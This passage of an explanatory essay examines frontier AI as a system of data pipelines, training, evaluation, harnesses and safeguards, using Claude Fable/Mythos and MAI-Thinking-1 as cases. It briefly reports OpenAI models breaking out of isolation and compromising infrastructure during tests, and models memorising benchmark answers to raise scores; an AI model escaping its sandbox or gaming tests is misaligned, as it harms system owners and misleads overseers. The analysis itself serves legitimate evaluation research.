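# Frontier AI Development as a System: Evaluation, Data, Infrastructure, Post-Training and the Attribution of Capability and Safety

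## What a frontier model is made of, and the claim about systems

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best known are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or commands. People usually speak of such a model as a single neural network with fixed abilities and a fixed character. In this view, testing shows what the model "can" do, and a safety team determines whether it "is" safe.

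Many developers and researchers now argue instead that what users experience under a model's name depends on both the system that produced the network and the system that runs it. On this view, a benchmark score or safety finding describes a particular combination of parts, and may no longer hold if one part changes. This matters in practice because a developer can test one combination and sell another under the same name.

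This question needs narrower terms than "model". The *network*, or the *weights*, means only the trained numerical parameters and the architecture (the fixed pattern of calculations that uses them). The *development system* is everything that produces the weights: data pipelines, training infrastructure, rewards, evaluations and the people who choose among them. The *deployed system* is the weights plus the serving software, prompts, harness, tools and safeguards through which people use them.

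### From raw text to weights

Claude Fable 5.1 is a convenient model to follow because Anthropic released the same network as two products. The *System Card* (2026), published with the release on September 1, describes Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone may use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to vetted people and organisations. The pair released in November also shares one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

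Anthropic started with the data pipeline. Its crawler, ClaudeBot, collected public web pages, and the company added public and private datasets and synthetic data (text generated by other models). It then removed duplicates and filtered the material with methods including classification, which automatically sorts items into categories.

In *pre-training*, the first and largest training stage, a network learns to predict text. For each position in the training data, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training software slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program takes some grasp of proofs and programs, so the network builds up a good deal of knowledge and skill this way. The network described in Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*,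 has about a trillion parameters, and its main pre-training run covered 30 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI notes that pre-training leaves open how the model should behave, how it should solve long tasks, and how much computation it should spend on an answer.

*Post-training* fills in much of that. Developers train the network on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an output, a *reward signal* scores it, and the training software makes similar outputs more or less likely. The score can depend on whether a program passes its tests, which answer a person prefers, or how a second model grades the output. Anthropic says its goal for Fable is an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's "constitution", its statement of the values Claude should have. Paid workers help by choosing between outputs and by trying to provoke bad ones.

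Training produces many networks before the final one, and Anthropic saves snapshots at various points. It also makes a "helpful-only" variant without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Several of the biological-risk scores in the system card come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them. Even a reader who cares only about weights therefore needs to know which set of weights produced a given score.

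Anthropic then decides whether to release the model by comparing test results with thresholds it set in advance. It draws on automated tests, trials with human participants and outside experts who attack the model to find its faults. In this case, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. It still released the model because it rated the remaining risk as low, though not negligible, with protections such as real-time classifiers and access controls in place. The decision therefore depended on these protections as well as the weights.

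### From weights to a screen

A file of weights can't produce outputs without a *serving stack*, the hardware and software that run the network for users. The stack's settings include the number formats for the arithmetic, the routing of requests to machines, and the rule for picking each token from the network's probabilities. Another setting controls whether the model "thinks" by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

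Such settings are easy to lose track of. Gray Swan, a company that attacks models to test their security, found that some of its runs for earlier Claude system cards had been published as "without thinking" when the models had been thinking. A changed default in Anthropic's programming interface had turned thinking on whenever a tester left the setting blank.

The *system prompt* is text that a product's operator places before the user's conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The benefit did not appear in long test conversations about elections, where the share of appropriate responses was 90% (±5 points) without a system prompt and 88% (±6 points) on the chat site.

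A chatbot needs little beyond this, but an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, also needs a *harness*. The harness builds the model's input, runs the model's calls to *tools* (such as a search engine, a command line or a file editor), handles errors and controls when the work stops. For example, if the task is to repair a program, the harness sends the task to the network, and the network's output contains a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text so far and calls the network again. This repeats until the output indicates that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

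*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment. This excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as the environment itself, such as the code under repair. Some writers use "scaffold" only for the material a developer assembles before a run, such as prompts and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that executes it. Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction, arguing that real systems keep reassembling the scaffold while they run. Many sources use the two words interchangeably.

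They divide the harness into eight functions:

- planning the steps of a task
- context and memory
- interfaces to tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach
- permissions, which settle what the agent may do without asking
- checking and logging
- the runtime, which handles retries and time limits

Sandboxes and permissions fail separately, though they look alike. A program can destroy the user's work inside a sandbox that is working correctly.

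The last part is *safeguards*, meaning protections outside the weights: input and output classifiers, usage monitoring, and limits on access. Fable's cybersecurity safeguard screens all traffic with a probe, a detector that examines the network's internal activity. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a second language model, whose output is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the exchange. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a person who asks Fable a question may get an answer from a different network. These blocks come from outside the weights, unlike refusals that Fable learned in post-training.

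### Where the claim comes from

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential version of the claim about systems in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, published that February on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. They defined a compound AI system as one that tackles tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They defined an "AI model" as just a statistical model, for instance one that predicts the next token. They observed that compound systems were producing more and more of the best results, and they expected this to continue as models improved. Part of the reason was cost. In their made-up example, tripling a model's training budget raises its success rate at programming contests from 30% to 35%, while software that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might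 reach 80%. They also argued that a system can use information newer than the training data, and that filtering a model's outputs gives firmer control than training alone.

One of their real cases shows how this complicates a comparison. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% with five worked examples in the prompt, behind the 86.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored under the same method. Google also reported a score of 90.04% in its launch material, which put Gemini ahead, but that score came from sampling 32 reasoned answers per question and taking the most common choice if enough of them agreed.

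The essay was advice to people who build applications about what to put around an existing model. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) is mostly about making the model. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, sorts developers into camps that work on architecture and training objectives, pre-training data, post-training, engineering, or prompts and context. He caricatures each camp as convinced that its own work matters most. The data camp thinks better data will improve any ordinary network, the post-training camp thinks it can rescue any base model, and the engineers think scale is all anyone needs.

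Raffel suspects that many frontier developers divide the work among semi-isolated teams along these lines, and he doubts that the problem splits so cleanly. For instance, the question of how to filter pre-training data to help a behaviour that post-training will bring out later does not belong to any single team. Interconnects' newsletter article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* raises the organisational side of this concern, applying the software saying "you ship your org chart" to AI training. It recommends separating teams only where they don't need to design things jointly.

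Microsoft AI made the strongest claim in its June 2026 report, calling model development "a system-level optimization problem". The company presents its model as the first output of a "hill-climbing machine", its slogan for the whole loop of data pipelines, training infrastructure, reinforcement learning environments and rewards, evaluations and safety tests. The company is describing its own method, and its thesis is about how to make better models quickly. That thesis has little to do with who or what has a capability once the model exists.

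So these writers were talking about different kinds of system. The compound-systems essay concerns deployment. Microsoft AI's machine is a development system, and four of Raffel's five camps work on development too. The phrase "it's the system, not the model" makes the two easy to confuse, and much of this argument depends on distinguishing them.

### The argument in premises

Put as strictly as its defenders' various statements allow, the argument has three premises.

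1. Each part of the development system leaves marks in the weights.
2. The same weights behave differently when the deployed system changes.
3. These effects of deployment are large, and they interact, so one cannot subtract them as a constant.

Defenders of the claim about systems conclude that a measured capability and a safety property each belong to a stated configuration, meaning particular weights in a particular deployment.

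Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1 in general, though how deep the marks go has to be measured. They can be as literal as a dimension of the network. When Microsoft AI settled the final shape of its network, it changed one internal width because the software that moves data between its chips needed a multiple of 512, and every copy of the weights reflects that change.

Fable and Mythos support premise 2 clearly because their weights are identical. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error between 1.6 and 2 points, and the gap is about twice its standard error, so luck could account for some of it. Anthropic's explanation is more helpful than the statistics. The company attributes the gap to tasks on which earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The tasks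 covered areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. The explanation comes from a launch-page footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the software blogger paddo (2026), who concludes that the lower figure is the score of "the model you are allowed".

That seems a fair description of what a customer gets. But the case is less tidy as evidence about weights. The network that scored 60.9% as Mythos did not reason any worse as Fable; on some tasks a safeguard kept it from finishing the work. "The same weights behave differently" covers several different things, and they do not all bear on the conclusions in the same way:

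- A system prompt or a retrieved document changes the network's input.
- A different number format or sampling rule changes the computation itself.
- A filter or a fallback model overrides the network, or replaces it.

Sometimes the part of a system that changes is how people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* argues that evaluators should treat the deployed configuration as the thing being tested, and supports this with two medical trials. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring rubric, but had the doctor and the AI assess each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Doctors'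 accuracy was 82–85% with this routine, against 75% with conventional resources. A comparison across two trials is weaker evidence than one within a trial, but it suggests that a "configuration" may have to include how people use the system, which the definition of a deployed system given above leaves out.

Of the two claims in Premise 3, the one about size is easier to illustrate, and "large" is accurate for some parts in some tests. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another, a sixfold difference that amounts to only five tasks. Other changes have very little effect. In one of Anthropic's tests of software exploitation, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, and the model's average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 possible milestones.

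The claim about interaction needs a little algebra. Write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

S(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is what the model contributes in any harness, and b(h) is what the harness contributes to any model. The *interaction*, c(m, h), is the part of the result that comes from the particular combination and can't be credited to either alone. If c were always zero, the systems claim would be a minor problem, because testers could estimate b(h) once, subtract it from every score, and go back to ranking models.

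Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that model A scores 40 in harness X and 50 in harness Y, while model B scores 45 in both. Their averages are equal, but A is worse than B in X and better in Y, so no correction for the harness will show which model is better in general.

Evidence that models and harnesses interact has to come from testing several models with each of several harnesses. The two Gemini scores are not such evidence, because GPT-4 might have gained just as much from 32 samples. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses the right design, and across six benchmarks its ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the task.

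The effect of safeguards also varies by test, so a constant correction cannot account for it. Safeguards lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench by about five points. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which consistently trigger the classifiers, they removed nearly all of Fable's advantage over Opus 4.8, and the company does not report separate scores for Fable. Mythos, which has the same weights but was run with the safeguards off, wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test built on Firefox's JavaScript engine.

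### What causes a property and what has it

The conclusions do not follow from premise 1, because a property can have causes outside the network and still belong to the network. A woman who learned French at school owes her French to teachers, textbooks and exams, but she can still speak it after the school closes. Similarly, data pipelines and rewards may explain everything a network can do without being part of what has the ability. If someone copies the weights to another company's computers, the effects of training go with them, while the development system stays behind.

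This somewhat weakens the slogans about model development. Raffel and Microsoft AI may both be right that good models come from joint work on data, rewards and infrastructure, but it would not follow that a capability belongs to anything larger than the weights. Their being right would still matter for how to organise a laboratory, whom to hold responsible when training goes wrong, and what a developer ought to disclose.

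Premise 1 does have a supporting role. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular harnesses, so the line between model and harness is not always sharp. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse with another, which is one plausible source of the interactions in premise 3. This effect of training is stored in the weights but becomes visible only when the deployment changes.

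The conclusions therefore depend on premise 2, with premise 3 needed to rule out correcting for the differences. Premise 2 is harder to defend than it may look, because someone who thinks that capabilities belong to networks can accept every measurement above. They can reply that the weights have the ability all along and a bad harness merely hides it, just as a violinist needs a violin to show their skill. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing to release in September 2026, fits either view. The company wrote that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. The tools could be revealing a skill the model already had or supplying part of it. Neither the wording nor a difference in scores can settle which without evidence of what the tools contributed.

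The conclusion about safety raises a similar question, but it rests on a different kind of evidence. Gertler and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of the company's own infrastructure and some third-party systems. The tests ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and the figure applies only to that evaluation. OpenAI also believes, based on retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, the evidence of safety applies to the deployed system, since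 the weights alone had not provided that protection.

However, adding safeguards can make a system's measured safety worse. In a passage of the system card that paddo quotes, Anthropic reports a slightly worse alignment result for Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks than for Mythos 5.1 alone. The older models used as fallbacks answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. Testing only the model without its fallbacks would therefore have made the product look slightly better aligned than it is.

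## How evaluation steers development

The choice of test matters well before there is a product to judge. A team developing a model tries a change, tests the result, and keeps the change if the score improves. The test therefore determines which of many possible networks the team builds, even though it doesn't change the weights directly.

Benchmarks, the standardised tests of AI, have steered the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them the "rulers of AI", meaning both measuring sticks and monarchs. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than crude statistical methods. The result helped cause a 25-year slump in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed other methods on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark,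 and funding returned. Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist interviewed in the article, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but have driven progress anyway.

Inside a company the decisions are smaller and far more frequent. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes them in detail.

### The ladder

Microsoft AI could not afford to try every idea on a network with a trillion parameters. Small trials are cheap, but they can mislead, because the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as the computing budget grows. The company therefore uses a *scaling ladder*, a series of networks that follow the same plan in rising sizes. The number of layers fixes almost everything else about a rung. The smallest rung has 12 layers and uses 365 million parameters for each token, and the largest has 78 layers and uses about 36 billion. (The totals are much bigger, because these are *mixture-of-experts*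 networks, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or "experts".)

To test a change, the engineers train models of several sizes with it and compare them with the current baseline. If the change brings an improvement that persists as the models get larger, it becomes part of the next baseline, and the engineers compare the next change with that.

This makes the order of the tests matter. An idea that helps only in combination with a second idea will fail if engineers test it alone first. Microsoft AI had a similar problem when it compared methods of load balancing, which spread tokens evenly among the experts. Which method did better could depend on whether there was a limit on the number of tokens each expert could receive. The company later removed the limit, which let it use a better balancing method.

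The tests also differ from the final run in length. Most architecture tests used 100 to 200 training tokens per active parameter, while the final network got about 860, because Microsoft AI wanted a fairly compact network that would be cheap to run. When Microsoft AI adopts a change that passes on the ladder, it is therefore assuming that the change will still help with longer training as well as at larger size.

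### What a drop in loss is worth

The basic measurement is *prediction loss*. The engineers take a text from outside the training data, look up the probability that the network gave to each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. To judge whether a drop is big enough to matter, Microsoft AI converts it into a saving in training cost. It first fits a curve to the baseline's results on the ladder:

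L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here C is the cost of training and L is the loss that the baseline reaches at that cost. E is a floor that no amount of training gets below. A sets the size of the part that training can reduce, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. Call the whole curve f. If a changed network reaches loss L′ at cost C′, its *efficiency gain* is

EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

The top of the fraction is what the baseline would have to spend to reach the same loss.

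An example with invented numbers shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. Let A = 10, α = 0.1 and E = 1.5, and let both networks train for C′ = 10^20 operations. The baseline's loss is 10 × 0.01 + 1.5 = 1.600. Suppose the changed network reaches L′ = 1.598. The baseline would reach the same loss when 10·C^(−0.1) = 0.098, so C = (10/0.098)^10, or about 1.22 × 10^20. EG is therefore about 1.22, so reducing the loss by 0.002 is equivalent to training the baseline with about 22% more compute.

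At a larger scale, the same 0.002 reduction in loss would represent a larger efficiency gain. This baseline's loss at 10^25 operations is about 1.532, already close to the floor, and lowering it by another 0.002 would take 92% more compute. Raw losses from different rungs are therefore hard to compare, which is a good reason to convert them into efficiency gains. But the conversion also magnifies errors. At 10^20 operations, an error of 0.001 in the measured loss changes the efficiency gain by about a tenth.

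"Cost" is also ambiguous. Microsoft AI usually counts arithmetic operations, because established designs have often had years of speed improvements that would make a newcomer look bad on the clock. A company pays for time on its machines, though, and the two counts can disagree. MAI's own layout alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. The engineers compared it with a more common layout that has experts in every layer, including one expert that every token uses. These are the efficiency gains that Microsoft AI reports for the common layout, with MAI's own as the baseline:

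| Test category | Cost in operations | Cost in training time |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| STEM | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| Code | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Multilingual | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The common layout is slightly better when measured by operations, but the 1.03 figure has no error bar, so the two layouts may be tied. The common layout is clearly worse when measured by training time, and Microsoft AI kept its own. Training time depends on the company's chips and on how well its software ran each layout, so a laboratory with different infrastructure could reasonably have chosen the common layout.

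Judging a design by training time can also lead a team to reject a good idea too early. Measured in operations, the third generation of MAI's network was 1.40 times as efficient as the second, and the fourth was 1.69 times as efficient, an improvement of about 21% over the third. But the fourth generation at first used only 16% of the chips' rated speed, down from 22%. Together, these changes imply that it achieved roughly 12% less per hour of chip time than the third, and a team judging by that initial result would probably have dropped the design. More engineering then raised utilisation to 20%, which put the fourth generation about 10% ahead. These comparisons are rough because the job moved from 4,096 to 8,192 chips at the same time.

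Developers do not always choose the highest-scoring option. Going from 256 experts to 512 brought an efficiency gain of up to about 1.19, and 1,024 experts brought about 1.35. Microsoft AI chose 512 to balance quality against the cost of training and serving.

### Who sets the weights

All of these comparisons need a single number, and Microsoft AI has nearly 40 tests. It groups them into five categories, scores each test relative to a fixed reference model, averages within the categories and combines the results:

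Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

The scores are losses, so lower is better. Microsoft AI says openly that the weights reflect its priorities. Because coding has a weight of 0.5 and multilingual text has a weight of 0.05, a one-point improvement in coding offsets a ten-point worsening in multilingual text. Suppose a change lowers the coding loss by 2% and raises the multilingual loss by 10%. The target would improve by 0.5 × 2% − 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, and the engineers would keep the change. If all five weights were 0.2, the target would get worse by 1.6%, and they would reject it.

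Weighting the evaluations differently might not have changed the choice of layout. A team that cared only about general knowledge would have preferred MAI's layout by either count, and one that cared only about mathematics would have seen the common layout lead by just 6%, its largest margin.

Microsoft AI chose its training data mix to minimise this same target, and code made up 54.6% of the resulting 30 trillion tokens. The mix used 0.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens in the general multilingual collection. For graduate-level physics alone, the company found that more PDFs and more scientific and mathematical web pages were associated with a lower loss, while more code didn't seem to help. If the target had put most of its weight on physics, the company would presumably have chosen more papers and less code. It is much harder to guess how different the finished assistant would be after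 post-training.

Even with the weights settled, the ladder can lead to the wrong choice. The method depends on the option that does better on the lower rungs also doing better at the top, and Microsoft AI found a counterexample in its own earlier work. It had compared two data mixes, one about half code and the other much richer in science. In small networks, the science-heavy mix gave the lower loss on held-out STEM texts. In networks with 23 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mix led early on, but the curves crossed midway through training and the code-heavy mix finished with the lower STEM loss.

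Microsoft AI suspects that two sources of good scientific text were the cause. They contained many near-duplicates and made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix but only 0.3% of the other. They may have helped a small network a great deal but offered too little variety for a large one. The company now pays more attention to how a mix's results change with network size.

### Why Microsoft AI tests on private text

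Questions from public benchmarks leak into training data. Researchers post them on GitHub, typically with solutions, and companies that train on public code take them in. Microsoft AI saw a symptom of this when data meant to improve coding also raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge. A developer who took that result at face value would have concluded that training on code improves general knowledge, and would have added more code.

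To limit the problem, the company excludes Hugging Face (a site where researchers share datasets) and its mirrors from the training data. It also runs a program that searches all its training sources for overlapping 20-item sequences and treats texts as duplicates at 80% similarity. It found these methods accurate but imperfect, so it also built private tests that it is confident do not exist elsewhere on the web.

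Answer formats can also distort scores. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU measures knowledge only in models that can already handle multiple-choice questions, and during pre-training this ability tends to appear only at a surprisingly large model size. Smaller models could score near chance regardless of how much they know. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, requires each answer to be inside a particular formatting command, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, mixes Windows and Unix line endings. A training dataset can therefore raise a score just by containing the formatting that a benchmark uses.

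Format seems to matter less for a finished reasoning model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with various prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions. A developer using the benchmark to choose between two changes could therefore easily miss a real improvement of a few points. Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the test.

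Prediction loss avoids many of the problems with scoring written answers. The network does not have to write an answer, so it can't get the format wrong. Each prediction is based on the actual preceding text, so an early mistake doesn't affect later ones. The measurement takes little compute because it uses the same calculation as pre-training and doesn't require generating long reasoning or running a second model to grade the result. Almost any relevant text can serve as a test, whereas good exam questions take several rounds of work with experts. Microsoft AI uses private code from its own projects, worked solutions that it commissioned from vendors, and sessions from internal testing of earlier models.

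Prediction loss does not directly measure what people want from a model, such as working programs and correct answers. These depend heavily on post-training, which would be too expensive to run for every candidate mix. Microsoft AI calls finding the metrics that best predict later performance a "fundamental open challenge". It based at least one pre-training decision on later results. Towards the end of pre-training, it reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, less than is common, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning.

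Private texts also reflect whoever collected them. A low loss on Microsoft's code partly measures familiarity with how Microsoft's engineers write. This does not seem to have biased the results in Microsoft's favour. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro beat Microsoft's model on all four private tests that Microsoft used to compare itself with other developers, including one made from Microsoft's own training software. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the texts, and even with them, most commercial interfaces don't let users measure loss.

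### Coding benchmarks that wore out

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Thinking-1 with public benchmark scores, including 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro replaced an earlier benchmark, and the history of the two illustrates what happens when a whole industry optimizes for the same test.

The original SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's repair. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of those tasks that experts had checked. Eighteen months later the company stopped reporting scores on it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`,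 which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were extremely difficult or impossible for a model given only the description. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. Without such memories, a model can score only in the low eighties, and remembering is the easiest way to score higher. Developers who keep whatever raises the score therefore select for models that have been exposed to the test.

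OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken as well, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete repair, and human reviewers put these at 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

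*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July, five months after the recommendation and a month after Microsoft AI's report. Ganhotra notes that developers already know about the memorisation problem. OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both carried footnotes about it next to the scores. Developers have also begun to publish results on internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE, which nobody outside the company can check. Secrecy protects these benchmarks from leaks but also keeps outsiders from finding their mistakes, and Microsoft AI's private texts have the same weakness.

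Keeping test data private may not make a benchmark last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half had saturated, meaning that they no longer separated models well. Expert curation made benchmarks more resistant to saturation, but keeping the test data private made no difference.

### Picking the best of many

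A score can mislead without any leak if a developer tests several versions and publishes only the highest result. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let certain companies test many variants privately and reveal only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4.

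To see how much this could help, the researchers, many of whom work for Meta's smaller competitor Cohere, submitted one network twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger network received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants could be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are.

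They also audited the Open LLM Leaderboard and checked 394 claims that one model was better than its neighbour in the ranking. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants. The data therefore cannot establish the order of most neighbouring models on that board, which makes private testing a secondary problem there, though it may well be unfair.

Training for a leaderboard changes the model itself. Singh and colleagues kept the training budget fixed and raised the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

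In an extreme case, the scores published for a model may not all come from the same network. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the winning score, even when no one games the benchmark. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a ranking of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two entries shared first place with 79.2%. By repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the entries again, the study estimated that about 0.9 points of the winning score came from luck. Of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving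 it takes four times as many tasks, and keeping the tasks private does not reduce it.

The same thing must happen to some degree inside a development loop, where engineers compare far more candidates than most leaderboards list. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models in its experiments on data mixes alone. Loss averaged over a large body of text is probably less affected by luck than a count of passes on 500 tasks, but the engineers are also trying to detect much smaller differences. To choose the final mix, they trained models on a few promising candidates with about 2.8 times as much compute and picked the best from those runs. This second round gives a candidate that did well only by luck a fair chance of losing, but it would not detect a mix that happens to suit Microsoft's private texts and little else.

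## What data pipelines leave in the weights

Before Microsoft AI could compare data mixes, it had to turn raw web pages, PDFs, books and code into datasets. Much of that work consists of deciding what to exclude from the training data. The company's crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion web pages. Only 4.6 billion English pages of general text remained at the end of the process, alongside separate collections for science, code and other languages.

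### From crawl to training mix

A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes the text with menus, scripts and layout, so engineers first run a program to extract the text. Off-the-shelf extractors tend to drop equations and code while keeping the sentences around them, so Microsoft AI built a separate extractor for science pages. It splits each page into sections and has a language model mark each one "keep" or "remove", but the model writes no text of its own. For Wikipedia, the company got better results from the raw markup than from cleaned-up text, even though the markup is about three times as long.

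The engineers then filtered out adult content, blocked domains, and pages that broke company policy, which left 794 billion pages. They also dropped websites that contained a lot of AI-generated text, because Microsoft AI wanted its network to learn from people rather than other models. A later filter scored the English pages on qualities such as factual reliability and educational value, and the engineers discarded the lowest-scoring 70%.

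In between, they removed duplicates. Repeated text encourages a network to memorise, and it hurts large networks more because they run out of new information sooner. The pipeline looks for several kinds of repetition:

- menus, footers and other boilerplate that recurs across pages
- exact copies
- near copies
- pages that a website generated from one template, such as online calculators
- texts that different people wrote independently but that come out almost the same, such as solutions to a standard programming exercise

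Removing exact copies cut the crawl from 794 billion pages to 423 billion, and removing near copies left about 190 billion.

To set the proportions of the mix, the engineers divided the data into about ten categories. They alternated between adjusting the proportions of datasets within a category and the proportions of the categories themselves, and they allowed no dataset to repeat more than eight times. Good mathematics data is scarce, at about 300 billion tokens, so they trained the network on it more than five times on average. They used only about half of the available general web text.

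### The drop order

The same document often appears in more than one dataset. Microsoft AI handles this with a *drop order*, a ranking of all its datasets. When the pipeline finds near or semantic duplicates across datasets, it keeps the copy in the highest-ranked dataset and deletes the others. A dataset's contents therefore depend on which datasets rank above it.

Overlap between datasets complicates any *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one part and keeps the rest fixed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a textbook collection and a web-lesson collection each hold 100 billion tokens and share 60 billion of them. Together they contain 140 billion distinct tokens. For simplicity, assume that each billion of these is equally useful.

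| Drop order | Textbooks keep | Web lessons keep | Loss from removing web lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks first | 100 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Web lessons first | 40 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |

The network is trained on the same 140 billion tokens under either order. But an engineer who removes the web lessons after deduplication would call them a minor source under the first order and the more valuable of the two under the second. If she removes them before deduplication, the textbooks keep all their tokens and the dataset loses 40 billion tokens under either order.

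Suppose textbooks rank first and a colleague improves the program that extracts them. The program recovers another 20 billion tokens, all of which were already in the web lessons. The textbooks grow to 120 billion tokens, the web lessons shrink to 20 billion, and the total stays at 140 billion. A new ablation would show the textbooks contributing more than before, even though the training data contains no new text.

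It helps to write the value of a dataset D as

V(D | M) = L(M) − L(M + D)

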